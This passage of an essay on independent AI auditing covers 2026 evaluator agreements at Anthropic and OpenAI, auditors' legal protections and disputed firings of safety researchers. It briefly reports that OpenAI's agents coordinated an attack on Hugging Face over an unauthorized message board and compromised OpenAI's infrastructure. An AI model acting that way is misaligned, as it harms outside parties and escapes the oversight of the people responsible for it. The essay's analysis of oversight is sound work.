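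The letter is less demanding than the 2022 proposal on the central question of who chooses and pays the evaluators. Its signatories did not ask for someone other than the company to choose the evaluators, and they ruled out payment only if it depends on the findings.

Two unnamed people familiar with negotiations over publication told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the previous month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Another source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what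 outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and office space, and notes that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026).

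METR published its first results on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

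METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic did not suppress this unwelcome finding.

METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. But they cannot weigh that material themselves and must trust METR's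 judgment, so heavy redaction makes the choice of auditor more important. The open letter might not rule out such redactions, since it allows them for critical intellectual property.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessment.

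| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and staff; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, found by studying models' internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
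| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | A handful of models for six weeks |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own use, the role resembles an internal audit with outside help more than a third-party audit.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information, while the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee gets the full version. Transluce also may not publish anything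 about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because risks from unreleased models are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo adds that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

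These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

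### The Hugging Face investigation

The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face hack is a useful test of the five design features in the 2022 paper. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

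An incident had prompted the investigation, so the target was clear, but the scope was narrow. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13. METR says it did not examine related incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had invited the investigators. They could not query the main model.

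No oversight board set professional standards for the work, so METR relied on its own policies. The investigation did best on disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the cases marked in the text.

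The six-day investigation gave the public a useful independent account of how the agents behaved, but it was too short to establish why they behaved that way or whether the fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

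### Public or private auditors

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators he proposed to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. The study of supplier audits is a reason to take such ties seriously, although METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that the ties have not made METR compliant.

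Public auditors would have the authority that METR lacks. But Raji and colleagues thought a fully public system was unlikely in the near term, because government agencies had nowhere near the necessary staff, expertise or speed. The FDA, for instance, had largely accepted companies' own benchmarks for AI medical devices. Raji and colleagues therefore proposed private auditors under public oversight.

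Gujarat's experience supports that combination. The state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing, but the plants hired auditors who falsified their reports. Reporting improved when someone else assigned the auditors, paid them and checked their work. But accurate reports mattered because the regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. Under the 2026 agreements, AI companies still choose their own evaluators, and no regulator repeats a sample of the tests.

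## Legal protection for auditors and legal rights of access

METR and the other embedded evaluators work by invitation. A company can try to stop an auditor it has not invited, and Raji and colleagues give three examples. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram, which Facebook owns, threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German group examining its algorithm. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, served civil society watchdogs with subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

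Projects that collect data from volunteers are especially easy to interrupt, because a company can claim that they violate privacy or intellectual property rights. The company may never have to prove the claim in court, since a small research group can rarely afford a long case. Companies can also keep auditors out without making legal claims, for example by putting up a paywall or designing a product so that outsiders cannot tell what to test.

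### US computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Auditors worry about the law because companies' terms of service often ban the fake accounts and automated data collection that an audit may need. If violating those terms also violated the CFAA, a company could make an audit of itself illegal by adding a clause to its terms.

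Raji and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union, the academic Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin campaigned against this use of the law, and they cite two rulings. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington to protect them from prosecution. The court concluded that merely breaking a public website's terms of service does not violate the CFAA, and it dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were not a crime. It did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such audits. Other courts do not have to follow its reading of the CFAA, because it is a trial court.

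*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police officer who took money to look up a license plate in a database he could use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the phrase covers people who enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This should help an auditor who looks only at what any account holder can see. But the Court left open whether an area is off limits only when a technical barrier such as a password protects it, or also when a contract or policy forbids entry.

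Neither ruling stops a company from closing an auditor's account or suing for breach of contract. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) also thought that AI developers could use the CFAA against researchers who make a model behave in unintended ways, though they acknowledged that the legal analysis is complicated. OpenAI had already alleged that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's lawsuit.

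A second US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It hampered security researchers so much that they asked for an exemption. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also applies to the search for security flaws, which may not include testing for racial bias.

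### Vetting auditors or judging their conduct

Raji and colleagues argue that fear of lawsuits or retaliation can weaken an audit, so they want professional standards to define the limited conditions under which an auditor is liable. Following the standards would give auditors some protection, and an auditor who misused an auditee's information could lose their credential. Raji and colleagues do not explain what would make the standards binding on a company that wants to sue. A professional body cannot cancel a company's rights under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the protection would probably need legislation or the company's consent.

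Protection that depends on a credential could also exclude journalists and the communities an algorithm affects, who have found many of the harms. Raji and colleagues would accredit journalists as well as academics because, they argue, academics tend to pursue questions new enough to publish, which may not be the ones that matter to other people. This would help an established newsroom, but it would do less for a tenants' group that suspects a screening tool of bias. Under the 2022 proposal, such a group would mainly take part by filing a complaint and hoping an accredited auditor pursued it.

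Longpre and colleagues would protect anyone who follows certain rules, whatever their credentials. They asked AI companies to promise voluntarily not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) or suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, avoid harming users, leave other people's private data alone and promptly report any flaws. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days.

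In a dispute, someone would review the researcher's conduct, and Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. They argue that these promises would not help criminals, because anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. A researcher without an institutional affiliation could qualify, but would learn only afterwards whether the protection held. Accreditation offers more certainty in advance, but it is open to fewer people.

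Account suspensions are harder to handle this way, because a company's automated filters may not reliably distinguish researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Requiring approval brings back some of the vetting that the legal safe harbor avoids, and Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could choose only a few partners or exclude its critics. As an alternative, they propose an open appeals process for suspended accounts.

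### What companies had promised

According to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of service of the leading AI companies in March 2024 prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Much of the other evidence comes from the authors' own experience and informal talks with colleagues, so it shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were.

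Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as break-ins to user accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear.

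The embedded evaluator agreements of 2026 give much deeper access than a safe harbor would, but only to organizations that the companies chose. They do not protect an uninvited researcher who tests a public chatbot. Even a perfect safe harbor would leave the company free to withhold its data, because the company would only be promising not to sue researchers.

### The European right to data

Auditors can sometimes win access through the courts. Fair housing groups, a union, consumers and job seekers, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, had to demand access to Facebook's advertising system as part of a settlement before they could study whether it discriminated. But this route requires a lawsuit, and the settlement gives access only to its parties, and only to the system it covers.

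The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, created a more general right of access. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, explain that Article 40 lets independent researchers at research organizations apply to study the systemic risks of very large online platforms and search engines. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or fundamental rights. If the researchers pass vetting, a national regulator can require the platform to provide the data for their project. The platform must comply or offer an effective alternative.

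This is close to the mediated access that Raji and colleagues propose, because a public body vets the researcher and the company does not choose who gets access. Terzis and colleagues point out that the law is less clear on whether access extends to a platform's infrastructure. This matters because a platform's "algorithm" may be many changing systems, and a file of data may not show how they work together. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 created no equivalent right and only requires the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to data and issue guidance.

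Article 40 does not help someone who wants to study a hiring tool or a welfare algorithm, because neither is a large platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act covers many such systems but gives researchers and civil society no right to data or models, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, which compares types of audit using the design features from the 2022 paper. Developers of high-risk systems must assess whether their products meet the rules before selling them. For some products, an outside body must also check the documentation, but it does so to confirm that the product complies, whereas a researcher might ask whether a compliant product still harms people.

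*Addressing the regulatory gap* recommends amending the AI Act to give outsiders access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. It also recommends extending access under the Digital Services Act to journalists and nongovernmental organizations.

### Retaliation against insiders

Auditors also rely on employees, who know where the problems are and can explain what the records mean. In one of the 13 schemes in the 2022 survey, a US Federal Aviation Administration program, a whistleblower's complaint can lead public inspectors to examine a company's documents. Employees of AI companies who work with a private auditor have no regulator to protect them from their employer.

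A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how exposed safety employees can be. OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said it had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

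All three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed.

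Wang's case was different, because OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She also says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI denies retaliating and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI said it agreed with the former employees' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

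Later reports focused on Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, rather than METR. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, so the setting alone proves little.

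The public evidence does not establish who is right. A company that opens its records to auditors has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share. But OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons when Forlini reported on the dispute, so other employees could not tell which conduct had led to the dismissals. The former employees asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A clear statement would help future audits whether or not these dismissals were justified.

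Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter about the case, dated October 29. Constantin reports that they asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. The lawmakers also said that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. If that is true, an auditor who could speak freely with staff might have learned of the problem before the damage occurred.

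### What open weights change

A researcher who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't need an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason why so many researchers tested Meta's Llama models. The CFAA should also matter much less. This is an inference from the wording of the law, but it is hard to see how someone could exceed their authorized access to a computer they own.

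Auditors can still face legal risks when a model's weights are public, because people who download a model usually accept a license that can restrict them. According to Longpre and colleagues, the license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, and Meta could revoke access at its discretion. Meta could not delete the user's copy, but continuing to use it might then breach the license or infringe copyright. These terms would be awkward for an auditor investigating whether a model reproduces copyrighted books. Licenses differ, so auditors need to check the terms of the exact version they test.

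Privacy and criminal law also still apply to auditors. Language models can reveal personal information from their training data, and an auditor who extracts and publishes it could harm the people concerned and face claims from them. Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately generating certain images is illegal in some places, even to test a model. A company's safe harbor cannot excuse this either, so they want governments to protect responsible testing of illegal content.

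Open weights would probably have been little help to the researchers whom Facebook and Instagram threatened. They were studying which advertisements and posts reached people on a live platform, which depends on users' data and advertisers' choices as well as on a model. They would still have needed the company's cooperation, a right to its data or volunteers willing to share what they saw.
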